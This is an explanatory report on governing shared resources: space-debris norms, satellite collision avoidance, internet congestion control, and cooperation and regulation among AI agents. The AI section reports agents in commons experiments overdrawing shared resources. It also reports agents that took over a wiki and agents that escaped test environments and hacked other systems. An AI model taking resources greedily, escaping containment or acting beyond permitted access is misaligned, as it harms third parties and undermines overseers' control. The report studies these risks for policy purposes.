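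The 51% still represents a real change in behaviour. Constellations dominate this weight class, and their operators have their own reasons to bring old satellites down. A dead satellite endangers its owner's other satellites first, as in the example of the single owner. The five-year rule may also have contributed, but the 25-year rule cannot have caused the change, because these satellites already met it.

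Norms may also have influenced where operators put their satellites. A designer who has to meet a disposal limit can choose a lower orbit, where drag will bring the satellite down in time. But a lower orbit also shortens the distance signals travel, which makes it attractive for internet services. ESA's data don't show how much each motive mattered.

Geostationary orbit gives better evidence that norms matter, because drag has no effect there. An operator has a commercial reason to clear its own slot for a replacement, but could do so without raising the old satellite all the way to the graveyard orbit. Raising it the full distance uses about as much fuel as three months of normal operation. Most operators do it anyway, to a height given by the IADC's formula.

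The controlled re-entry of a rocket stage also uses fuel and earns nothing, so norms and licence conditions probably account for part of the improvement. Another part comes from the constellations, whose frequent launches add many well-managed stages to the count.

The record on explosions is mixed. Accidental break-ups averaged 9.8 a year over the last two decades, close to the average of 9.3 for the whole space age. Far more objects are now in orbit, so the average object has become less likely to break up by accident. The number of break-ups in which at least half the fragments would stay in orbit for more than 25 years fell from 1.7 a year to 1.2. But some designs with known faults still fly, and in 2024 break-ups added more than 3,000 fragments to the catalogue, mostly because of faults in propulsion systems.

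### Success or delay

The debris norms can be seen as a success for voluntary rules. A small group of space agencies, including rivals, agreed on technical guidelines and kept meeting. They had to work with one another again, and each stood to lose satellites if the others were careless. Regulators then gave the guidelines legal force in their own countries without waiting for a treaty. Without these norms, it would be hard to explain why operators move retired satellites to graveyard orbits.

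Voluntary debris norms can also be seen as always arriving late. Shortening the 25-year limit took two decades, and the traffic changed completely in the meantime. If operators had disposed of 90% of the 466 satellites launched in 2017, 47 would have remained. With 4,000 satellites launched a year, the same success rate leaves 400, and reducing that to 40 takes a 99% rate. ESA considers the common 90% target too low to reduce the amount of debris and says that disposal has to come close to 100% in the near future.

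The first reading describes well how the rules spread, but the second better describes the state of the orbits. When ESA projected the current pattern of launches, explosions and disposal 200 years ahead, the resulting risk was four times a reference level based on traffic in 2014, before the large constellations.

Faster disposal would help, but as Lewis's calculations showed, a fleet can dispose of nearly all its satellites and still be above its runaway threshold. Disposal rules may even leave room for more launches, as better tracking did in the example, because each satellite poses less risk to the rest. An orbital-use fee or a cap with tradable permits would act directly on the number of satellites, but either would require the kind of agreement that governments could avoid under the voluntary guidelines.

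## How satellite operators avoid collisions without a traffic controller

Satellites have to pass one another safely every day, but nobody has the authority to direct them the way an air traffic controller directs aircraft. Operators instead rely on warnings, their own judgement and agreements with one another.

### Aeolus and Starlink 44

In late August 2019, US military tracking data suggested that Aeolus, an ESA satellite that measured winds, would pass very close to Starlink 44, one of the first 60 satellites in SpaceX's internet constellation. The closest approach was due at 11:02 UTC on Monday 2 September, about a week after the first warning (ESA, 2019).

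Tracking data give a predicted position for each satellite and an estimate of the error. ESA's debris specialists combined these with the angle of the encounter to calculate the probability of a collision. In a simplified form,

P ≈ *R*² / (2σ₁σ₂) × e^(−*d*²/2σ₁²),

where *R* is the combined radius of the two satellites, *d* the predicted miss distance, σ₁ the uncertainty in that direction and σ₂ the uncertainty at right angles to it.

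Suppose *R* is 10 m and the predicted miss distance *d* is 200 m. With uncertainties of 1,000 m and 3,000 m, the collision probability is about 1 in 61,000. If better tracking cuts the uncertainties to 100 m and 300 m but leaves *d* unchanged, the probability rises to 1 in 4,400. At 30 m and 90 m, it is practically zero. The probability therefore often rises before it falls as tracking improves, so operators wait for new data as long as they can.

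For Aeolus, the collision probability kept rising. On Wednesday, ESA contacted the Starlink team, which replied within a day that it had no plan to act. On Thursday evening, the probability passed 1 in 10,000, ESA's threshold for a manoeuvre. By Sunday it was about 1 in 1,000, and controllers in Germany sent the commands to move the satellite.

Aeolus fired its thrusters three times on Monday morning, half an orbit before the encounter. A burn changes a satellite's altitude most on the opposite side of its orbit, so changing Aeolus's speed by about 10 cm per second was enough to raise it by the planned 350 m. It made radio contact as expected about half an hour after the predicted encounter. After any manoeuvre, the operator has to measure and share the new orbit, because other operators' predictions for that satellite are now wrong.

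SpaceX decided not to move its satellite partly because a bug in its alert system kept the company from seeing that the probability of a collision had increased, according to *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025). The early exchange still helped, because ESA could plan its manoeuvre knowing that Starlink 44 would stay on its predicted path.

### More than a thousand manoeuvres a day

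ESA's head of space safety, Holger Krag, said at the time that negotiating by email was no longer viable. SpaceX (2026) reported to the FCC that Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to the end of May 2026, or one every 76 seconds. That was 39% more than in the previous six months. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) gives a total of over 355,000 for the year.

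Most of these manoeuvres avoided risks that other operators would accept. SpaceX satellites move when the probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, whereas the industry standard is 1 in 10,000. The operator of a large fleet has good reason to be stricter, because if it ignored 200,000 passes with a risk of 1 in 100,000 each, it could expect two collisions.

A few objects cause many of the avoidance manoeuvres. Starlink satellites manoeuvred about 13,500 times to avoid the ten objects they dodged most often, including 1,809 times to avoid one Chinese satellite.

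### When both satellites move

Automation makes decisions faster, but independent decisions can cancel each other out. Suppose two satellites are heading for the same point and the software on each responds by raising its orbit 350 m. They will then meet 350 m higher up. If each chooses at random whether to climb or descend, they will move in the same direction half the time. It is also unsafe for each to wait for the other to move, because then neither will.

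A manoeuvre can also create a new danger, because it makes other operators' data out of date. SpaceX's *Stargaze*, a description of the company's tracking system, gives an example from late 2025. A Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 m from another operator's satellite. Five hours before the encounter, the other operator manoeuvred its satellite without sharing the new path, and the predicted distance fell to about 60 m. SpaceX's system detected the change, and the Starlink satellite reacted within an hour.

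SpaceX uses this case to promote its own service, but the problem is general. If the second satellite had also reacted automatically to the Starlink satellite's new path, each response could have made the other satellite's plan outdated.

### Right of way and shared flight plans

Under a fixed right-of-way rule, only one satellite moves, and its operator can assume the other will not change course. The Space Safety Coalition's *Best Practices for the Sustainability of Space Operations* (2024) proposes such rules, and dozens of companies and organisations have endorsed the document.

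| Satellites involved | Which one moves |
|---|---|
| One can manoeuvre better than the other | The better one |
| People steer both | The one travelling to or from its working orbit; otherwise the operators decide |
| People steer one, and the other dodges automatically | The automated one |
| Both dodge automatically | The one named in an earlier agreement |
| One carries a crew | The crewed one, unless the operators have agreed otherwise |

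The last rule makes sense because operators of crewed spacecraft often prefer to make the manoeuvre themselves so that they keep control of the situation. The rule for two automated satellites leaves the most undecided, and encounters between them will become more common as constellations grow.

SpaceX has agreed with some operators that when their satellites cross a Starlink orbit, they are responsible for avoiding a collision at first, and SpaceX takes over closer to the encounter. If the operator's first manoeuvre fails or only partly works, SpaceX still has time to act.

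A right-of-way rule works only if both sides agree that there is a danger. China told the United Nations in 2021 that its space station had twice dodged Starlink satellites, in July and October. The United States disputed that the satellites had come close enough to endanger the station. The Carnegie Endowment warns more generally that two analysts can agree that a risk exists but disagree about its size.

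Flight plans reduce such disagreements and protect other satellites nearby. A flight plan lists a satellite's predicted positions and speeds, with their uncertainties and any planned manoeuvres. Before a burn, the operator submits the new path to a screening service, which checks it against the paths of other objects. If the new path leads to another close approach, the operator can choose a different manoeuvre.

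Operators who share their plans still need a rule about who moves. If two operators submit new paths at about the same time, the service may check each against the other's old path and approve both, even if the new paths conflict. One plan has to take priority, such as the one that arrived first. Its operator must then follow it, because publishing a plan that the satellite does not fly can be worse than publishing none.

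### The CRASH Clock

Thiele and colleagues measure how much orbital safety depends on this work. Their CRASH Clock is the expected time until a possible collision between tracked objects in low Earth orbit if every satellite stopped manoeuvring and lost control of its orientation.

They divide low Earth orbit into shells 1 km thick and use the satellite catalogue to count the objects in each. They treat the objects like gas molecules moving in random directions, with an average relative speed of 4/3 of orbital speed. For *N* similar satellites in a shell of volume *V*,

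collisions per second ≈ (*N*²/2) × *Av*/*V*,

where *A* is the target area for a pair and *v* their relative speed. The full calculation adds up the rates for satellites, rocket stages and debris in all the shells.

The paper's figures imply roughly 3,600 satellites in one of its examples, a band 30 km thick at an altitude of about 550 km. A given pair would come within 10 m about once in 70 million days. But 3,600 satellites form about 6.5 million pairs, so some pair in the band would come that close about every 11 days on average.

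For all of low Earth orbit, the clock fell from 164 days on 1 January 2018 to 5.5 days on 25 June 2025. An updated version of the paper gives 2.5 days for 4 May 2026. New satellites caused most of the fall, and since about 2020 potential collisions between two satellites have contributed more to the result than those between satellites and debris. The clock was at 6.8 days at both the start and end of 2024, according to the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* (2026).

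The expected time is an average, so the first collision could come much sooner. Without manoeuvres, the probability of at least one collision within *t* days is 1 − e^(−*t*/τ), where τ is the clock's value in days. For a single day, that probability was 17% in June 2025. It is 33% when the clock's value is 2.5 days.

These values depend heavily on what counts as a possible collision. The main calculation counts any pass within 10 m, measured between the centres of two satellites, because some have solar panels that make them about 30 m long, though not every such pass would end in contact. With a threshold of 4.8 m, and smaller thresholds for debris too, the clock stood at 701 days in 2018 and 23 days in 2025. The value fell by a factor of about 30 in both calculations, so the trend is more reliable than any single value. The first version of the paper gave 2.8 days for June 2025, and Gizmodo's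 *New ‘CRASH Clock’ Warns of 2.8-Day Window Before Likely Orbital Collision* reported that figure before the estimate rose to 5.5 days.

Thiele and colleagues checked the assumption of random motion by simulating the actual orbits of June 2025. Objects passed within 100 m of each other about every 42 minutes, compared with every 60 minutes according to the formula.

The clock is most useful for judging how long operators could safely go without control of their satellites. It is not a forecast, because operators do manoeuvre. It also leaves out objects too small to track, and it does not measure whether debris has passed the runaway threshold or how fast a cascade would develop.

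### A constellation that stops responding

Satellites in a constellation run similar software and take commands from the same ground systems, so one fault could disable many of them at once. In The Space Review's *Debris with telemetry*, a fictional attacker steals a contractor's login and plants a faulty update that the satellites accept as genuine. Weeks later, 200 satellites in three constellations near 550 km stop responding to commands to fire their thrusters. Two of them collide within a day, and within three days debris is multiplying faster than drag removes it.

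The loss of control is plausible, since attackers disabled modems of the KA-SAT satellite network through its ground systems in February 2022. A collision within a day is much less plausible. By the formula above, 200 disabled satellites scattered around the 550 km band would take almost ten years on average to produce a possible collision among themselves, and working satellites could still dodge them. Tracked debris would add to the danger, but not nearly enough to make a collision likely that soon.

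The result changes if a whole fleet fails, because the number of pairs that could collide grows with the square of the number of disabled satellites. In June 2025, the expected time to a possible collision if nobody manoeuvred was about 6 days for collisions involving a Starlink satellite and 5.5 days for all objects. Losing control of Starlink alone would therefore be nearly as dangerous as every operator losing control, though other operators could still avoid some of the collisions.

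The risk of a collision would then depend heavily on repair time. With the clock at 2.5 days, the risk is about 10% if all manoeuvres stop for six hours and about 70% if they stop for three days. It may be lower in the first hours, because operators space the satellites in a constellation to keep them apart, and that spacing would break down only gradually without corrections.

A shared software fault could start a cascade by causing a first collision, with the fragments causing later ones. The later stages would still be slow, as in any runaway cascade. Thiele and colleagues compare the short-term effects of a major collision to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which did serious damage but did not end shipping.

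A permanent loss of control would be worse. Lewis's thresholds for constellations assume that working satellites can dodge, so a fleet that was safely below its runaway threshold could end up above it if its satellites could no longer do so. The danger would last longest at high altitudes, where drag is weakest.

A solar storm can also affect many operators at once. During the storm of May 2024, nearly half of all active satellites in low Earth orbit manoeuvred within three days to correct for extra drag. Position errors in such storms can reach several kilometres, so operators had trouble knowing which way to move their satellites, even though they could still fire the thrusters.

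An essay in The Space Review recommends that large satellites carry two independent propulsion systems, each with its own check on commands, and be able to avoid collisions without instructions from the ground. On-board avoidance would help if a ground station failed, but not if the avoidance software were faulty. Operators can limit the damage from ordinary bugs by updating a few satellites first, but this would not catch a fault that lies dormant until a set date, like the one in the essay.

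### Who issues the warnings

Most operators depend on the US military for warnings. Its 19th Space Defense Squadron screens orbits every eight hours and shares the results through Space-Track.org. The US Office of Space Commerce is building a civilian replacement, the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS). In April 2025, de Selding reported that the office expected TraCSS to be fully operational by January 2026, but in August 2026 SmallSat News still described the move from military to civilian services as under way.

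The European Union's Space Surveillance and Tracking partnership combines data from member states' sensors and sends collision warnings to operators. Britain's National Space Operations Centre (NSpOC) sends warnings to operators of UK-licensed satellites. NSpOC's *How we protected the UK and space in June 2026* (2026) reports 12% more collision risks in June than in May. Both services can advise operators to move a satellite but cannot force them to.

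SpaceX now offers a private alternative called Stargaze. It spots passing objects using nearly 30,000 star trackers, the small cameras that satellites use to determine their orientation. SpaceX says it delivers results within minutes, whereas other services take hours. Operators who share their flight plans get the warnings free, which gives them a reason to join. But if many operators came to rely on Stargaze, an error in it could mislead them all at once.

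The most detailed recent guidance is AIAA's *Orbital Safety Best Practices for Satellite Operators* (2026), which Amazon Leo, Eutelsat, Iridium and SpaceX signed with help from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA). It updates a 2022 text. Among other things, it asks operators to:

- share flight plans, generally at least three times a day in low Earth orbit
- move when the probability of collision exceeds 1 in 10,000, and consider moving at 1 in 100,000 if a collision would produce more than 50 fragments
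- reduce the probability to about 3 in a million or less
- check that the manoeuvre creates no new high-risk encounter in the next 48 hours that they could not avoid
- say publicly when a satellite can no longer manoeuvre.

When a satellite passes through another's working orbit, the operator of the satellite already there has more say in which one moves. The document also advises companies to choose orbits that avoid repeated encounters with the same neighbours. This could save operators much of the work that Starlink's closest neighbours now cause.

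Like the debris disposal norms, these practices are voluntary. The signatories argue that fixed regulations soon go out of date, though as operators they also have an interest in avoiding regulation. They admit that some of the practices are still aspirations. SpaceX told the FCC that many operators share no flight plans, and that Chinese and Russian operators often provide neither plans nor contact details. Some of the plans it receives are physically impossible, such as paths that would take a satellite in a stable orbit back into the atmosphere.

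Voluntary sharing is also the goal of international talks. Draft recommendations that the Office of Space Commerce (2026) published in June would encourage operators to share orbits and planned manoeuvres "on a voluntary and mutually accepted basis".

### Congestion control on the internet

The internet had a similar problem in the 1980s and solved it without a central controller. Computers send data in small packets, which pass through machines called routers. When packets arrive faster than a router can forward them, they wait in a queue, and when the queue is full the router discards the rest. Computers at the time resent the lost packets, often too soon, which added to the traffic that had caused the loss.

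In October 1986 this led to a congestion collapse, which Van Jacobson of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory described in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988). The connection between the laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, about 400 yards away, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Routers were busy, but much of their traffic was repeated data.

Jacobson's remedy was to treat a lost packet as a sign of congestion. In its basic form, a sender that detects a loss halves the amount of data it has in transit, then increases it slowly until the next loss. Suppose two senders share a link that carries 100 packets at a time, with one using 80 and the other 20. After a loss, they drop to 40 and 10. If each then adds packets at the same rate, they fill the link again at 65 and 35. The next two rounds bring them to 57.5 and 42.5, then to about 54 and 46, so they approach equal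 shares without exchanging messages.

The method spread quickly because it came with a new release of Berkeley Unix, an operating system whose networking code many manufacturers used. It also required no change to the routers and no agreement between senders. A computer that used it wasted less effort resending data, so its owner benefited even before others switched.

A sender can cheat this system by ignoring losses and keeping its speed while everyone else slows down. A program can also open ten connections and take ten elevenths of a link it shares with a sender that opens only one. In 1999, Stefan Savage and colleagues showed that even a receiver could trick an honest sender into going too fast. The system still works largely because most people never change the software that came with their computer, and because network operators can slow down heavy users.

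When a lost packet signals congestion on a computer network, the computer can send it again after a delay of milliseconds. Satellite operators have no equally harmless signal, because a collision destroys satellites and leaves debris. They can use close-approach warnings instead, but these prompt an operator to move a satellite, not to launch fewer.

Operators can also exploit right-of-way rules in orbit. Because the more capable satellite has to move, a company can save money by building satellites that cannot dodge and relying on others to avoid them. SpaceX counted fewer than 20 occasions in six months when another satellite moved for one of its own, excluding encounters covered by its agreements. That doesn't prove that others are shirking, since SpaceX's strict threshold for manoeuvring means its satellites usually move first. To address the problem, the Space Safety Coalition asks that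 satellites flying above 400 km be able to dodge, but only a licensing authority could require it.

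## Rules, standards and cooperation among AI agents

Satellite operators have disposal limits, right-of-way rules and shared flight plans, most of them voluntary. AI agents have nothing as complete. Their safe use of shared infrastructure depends on their own restraint, on standards that companies agree among themselves, and on laws that mostly cover one model or one firm at a time.

### Whether agents restrain themselves

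Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, describe many AI assistants that call the same online service, which slows down for everyone when traffic is heavy. Each assistant can take as much as possible for its user or hold back to keep the service fast. The assistants do not know one another and cannot negotiate a norm. Crawlers, the programs AI companies use to collect training data, have already caused a similar problem by overloading small code-hosting websites and knocking some offline.

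GovSim, a game that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) presented in *Cooperate or Collapse*, is the starting point for experiments on this problem. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that can hold 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish never recover.

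The agents can each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons left in the lake grow back to 100. If each takes 12 tons instead, the lake holds 80 tons at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, when the agents empty it. Each ends up with 32 tons, compared with 120 tons over a year at 10 tons a month.

Most of the 15 models tested never kept the resource going for the full 12 months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53% of runs. Among the more successful models, overuse rose by 22% when the agents could not talk, since they normally used the conversation to agree on a limit. These agreements were fragile, and the success rate fell from 53% to 33% when a greedy newcomer joined an established group of GPT-4o agents. Telling agents what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount kept the resource going four months longer on average.

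Newer models do better when they gain little by taking more. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) describes an experiment in which four agents shared a pool of money that doubled each round, up to $120. With equal power, GPT-5 and o3 preserved the pool in all five runs. The rules made this easier than in GovSim, because agents also earned points from whatever they left in the pool. Taking $3 earned an agent one point but reduced its share of the remainder by three quarters of a point, for a net gain of only a quarter of a point.

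Borah then let one agent choose last, after seeing what the others had taken. A "boss" had the same limit as everyone else, while a "king" could take everything that was left. The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

| Model | Equal power | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
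| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

For GPT-5, the cap on the last agent determined whether the pool survived. This supports limiting the largest users of a shared service, although the cap did not save the pool for the two smallest OpenAI models. With only five runs per setting, the exact percentages are unreliable.

Agents also show less restraint when a shared resource is scarce. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a shared energy reserve and told each to keep its own electricity supply running. The agents could not communicate. Groups running on GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve when demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 10 or 20% above that rate, all three groups overdrew the reserve and later ran short.

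According to the study's calculations, even purely selfish agents would have cut their use and preserved the reserve if they had given enough weight to their own future supply. The agents were too short-sighted to serve their own interests, which is a different problem from the one facing a satellite owner whose debris mostly endangers other people.

Restraint becomes even harder in large groups. Willis and colleagues told three models to act either selfishly or for the group, and had them write strategies for shared-resource games. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever was earning more. The population achieved 91% of the best possible result in the resource game when playing in groups of four, and 15% in groups of 64. A small group of cooperative agents can outperform its neighbours and attract imitators, but in a large group the selfish agents do well at the others' expense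 and their strategies spread.

The strategies could not negotiate and had only two actions, so the drop might be smaller in practice. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini also did well in groups of every size when all the agents had instructions to act for the group. The danger comes from what users have reason to choose, so a developer cannot remove it just by making cooperation possible.

Agents can also write their own rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents in a version of the fishing game propose laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Approved laws were binding. When fish were plentiful, groups that could make laws got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 75% of runs, compared with 52.5% for groups that could not. The difference could still be due to chance after allowing for the study's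 other comparisons.

When the lake could support only four of the five agents, the power to make binding rules hardly helped, and only one group in 40 succeeded. Agents often proposed removing a member but nearly always voted the proposal down. A reserve built up in better times helped more. Groups that started with a common fund succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, and all five agents survived in ten of those.

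### Standards among developers and operators

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* distinguishes changes to an agent itself from systems outside it that shape what it does. In road traffic, driver training changes the driver, while traffic lights and speed cameras shape driving from outside. Outside systems matter here because no company can train another company's agents.

Companies have agreed most readily on how agents communicate. OpenAI adopted Anthropic's Model Context Protocol in March 2025, and Google announced support for it the next month. In December 2025 Anthropic handed the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Google had already given the foundation its Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different companies pass tasks to one another. Agent2Agent's backers included Amazon, Microsoft, Salesforce and SAP.

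These protocols spread quickly because every company gains from being able to connect to more tools. They mainly specify how agents exchange requests, not how many requests an agent should make or when it should stop. They also make connections easier, which increases the number of agents that a failure can reach. A flaw in widely used protocol software would be a shared cause of failure for the agents that rely on it.

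Standards for identifying agents are less advanced, and no register covers all agents. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites, so a site can confirm that they came from OpenAI's service, but not which user sent the agent. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, set up a working group in 2025 to develop a common method. The Model Context Protocol's specification includes a procedure for checking permissions but makes it optional. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026.

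The slower progress is not surprising. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that an identifier is useful only if others recognise it, whereas tools that let a user interrupt an agent or undo its actions help even the first company to adopt them. The paper suggests that a certification system could warn agents not to deal with others that lack certain safeguards, much as web browsers warn people about sites that do not encrypt their traffic. An uncertified agent would then lose business, giving its developer a reason to seek certification even if the law did not require it.

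A registration system also raises privacy concerns. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* compares an agent's link to its owner with a car's number plate, which lets the authorities look up the owner without showing the name to the public. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a method that does not require every agent to register in advance. An investigator puts a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The company that supplies the agent's model can then search its records for the canary and find the account. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to remove them. For hostile agents, the paper uses canaries that survive paraphrasing and are hard to filter out without spoiling the agent's work. The method depends on the supplier's records, so it would not help with a model that someone downloads and runs on their own computer.

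Rate limits are the closest thing agents have to a speed limit. A service counts each customer's requests and refuses any above a set rate, usually with a standard "too many requests" message. Well-designed software then waits before trying again. Most large online services set these limits to protect their own machines.

However, a limit on each customer does not limit the total. Suppose a service can handle 30,000 requests a minute and allows each customer 60. If 1,000 agents with separate accounts all use their full allowance, demand is twice what the service can handle, even though every agent has obeyed the rule. The owner can add an overall limit, but the agents it turns away may move to another service and overload that one. One remedy in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* is a separate channel for agents, which a service could slow or close without locking out human customers.

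Websites without such controls rely on voluntary compliance. Many publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone, but a crawler can ignore it. Agents cannot enforce rules on one another either, as the HOLD and VETO messages of July 2026 showed, so *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also proposes "commitment devices", technical means of holding agents to their promises.

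Information about incidents is shared less freely than data between agents. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information on threats and vulnerabilities. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. Neither arrangement ensures that the owner of an affected website is told of an incident. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, told the public that OpenAI's agents had taken over the German wiki. OpenAI has since said it will set rules for disclosing such behaviour.

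### What governments require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to addressing chains of failure. Its preamble mentions an event that could start a chain reaction affecting a whole city or field of activity. The Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules.

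But each developer assesses its own model. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists interactions with other AI systems as a possible source of risk, but a developer knows little about how its rivals' agents behave or where its own agents will encounter them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The July 2026 incident may show what the Act covers. Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly starting that month, because their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the Act would not apply to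 one of the few known cases in which hundreds of agents did harm together.

Companies that use AI also have duties under laws that predate it. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, examined British rules for online platforms and financial services, data protection law and the AI Act. Under all of them, a firm is expected to identify its risks, put safeguards in place, watch for failures and correct them. This assumes the firm can know its risks, but some arise only when technologies from several suppliers interact. Those risks may go unnoticed until the finished system is in use, and no supplier could have warned the firm about them.

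Financial regulators have gone further than others in examining the dependencies that many firms share. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Supervisors combine these registers to identify the suppliers that the financial system could not easily do without. In November 2025 they named the first 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. All 19 are now under direct European oversight.

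Britain has had similar powers since January 2025. The Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and the financial regulators can then require them to test their resilience and report incidents. A year later the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury for not having named any.

These financial rules deal with dependence on a shared supplier, which is a common-cause risk. A regulator could use them to oversee a company whose model ran most banks' agents. They are much less useful against a cascade in which one bank's agent misleads another's while every supplier is working normally. They also apply only to the financial sector.

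The United States has no comparable federal law. Its main instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says the companies' terms were to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

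The Accord had no deadlines until early December, when the White House published some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

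As with the debris guidelines, dates make it easier to see who has complied. But all five commitments concern what happens inside one company. An auditor hired by OpenAI has no right to examine Google's agents or to study how the two companies' agents interact. Amazon and Microsoft, which own two of the largest clouds that agents run on, did not sign.

Three major bills before Congress would create binding rules, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). Each would provide for evaluations and set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make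 developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. None had become law by early December 2026. As Transformer describes them, the bills' main measures apply to individual developers and their models.

### The case for rules on aggregate risk

Most existing duties apply to a single model or firm, so nobody is responsible for quantities that depend on all of them together. One such quantity is the reproduction number, R, the average number of agents to which each affected agent passes a failure. Suppose a regulator approves any agent that picks up a failure in no more than 10% of its contacts with affected agents. Failures die out if each affected agent contacts 5 others, because R is at most 0.5, but they can multiply if each contacts 15, because R can then reach 1.5. The agents are identical in both cases, and no developer decides how many contacts there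 will be. Licensing satellites one at a time has the same weakness.

Supporters of government action add that nobody else has a reason to look for such risks. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* observes that companies pay for protection against attacks on themselves, so consultancies and cloud providers write about those attacks and neglect dangers to the whole system. The essay suggests that governments should fund research into realistic scenarios. They could also require or encourage developers to test how different companies' models interact and to publish the results, as developers now do for individual models.

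Some rules limit total activity and can be applied without establishing who caused a failure. During most of the trading day, American stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7%, whoever placed the orders. A cloud provider could similarly limit how many new servers all agents together can start per minute. This would have slowed the fictional disaster in the same essay, where agents flood one provider after another.

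Registers like those European banks keep would be a more modest step. If hospitals, power companies and airlines each reported which models and cloud providers their agents relied on, a regulator could see when too many of them depended on the same one.

### The case for liability and competition

The opposing view is that most of this infrastructure has owners with good reasons to protect it. A cloud provider loses customers when its service fails, and it can set its own limits, refuse dangerous traffic and charge more at busy times without waiting for a law. If a company's agents damage someone else's business, the victim can sue. Courts can judge each case on its facts, while a regulator would have to write rules for a technology that may look different in a year.

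Critics of new rules can also point out that researchers have measured little. Darius and colleagues knew of no earlier study that examined AI, systemic risk and interaction between agents together. Without a reliable value of R for any real deployment, anyone setting a legal limit on contacts between agents would be guessing. Such a limit would also cost large companies less than small ones, so it might leave more customers dependent on the same few suppliers.

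Experiments give some support to the argument for private agreements. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in games where each player gains by not cooperating. In a single round with no added arrangement, the models consistently failed to cooperate. Contracts and mediators (neutral third parties to which players can delegate their decisions) were the most effective at restoring cooperation.

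One of the games shows why a contract works. If both players cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose they sign a contract that makes anyone who defects pay the other player 2 points. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, it earns 2 points, while defecting earns only 1 after the payment. Against a defector, it also earns 2, while defecting earns 1 because the two payments cancel out.

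Such a contract needs players who know each other, can see what the other did and can collect the payment. Two companies whose agents trade every day could meet those conditions, but strangers whose agents read the same web page usually could not. Tewolde and colleagues also found that cooperation based on repeated play broke down sharply when partners kept changing, as they would on the open web.

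Liability does little to deter an operator when victims cannot trace the harm to it. Competition can add to the shared risk, because each firm gains by choosing the most accurate model, and if they all choose the same one, they will fail together more often. No customer would leave its supplier over that, because the supplier has done nothing wrong.

Private incentives therefore look strongest where a service has an owner and its failure directly affects its customers. They are weakest where a failure passes through several firms to people who have no contract with any of them. Registers, incident reports and joint tests could start now for those cases, because they don't require an agreed limit and would supply the missing measurements.

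Automatic cut-offs need more caution. In the fictional disaster, the cloud providers' lockouts only push the overload elsewhere. A regulator would have to test where the refused traffic would go before ordering every provider to install a similar cut-off.

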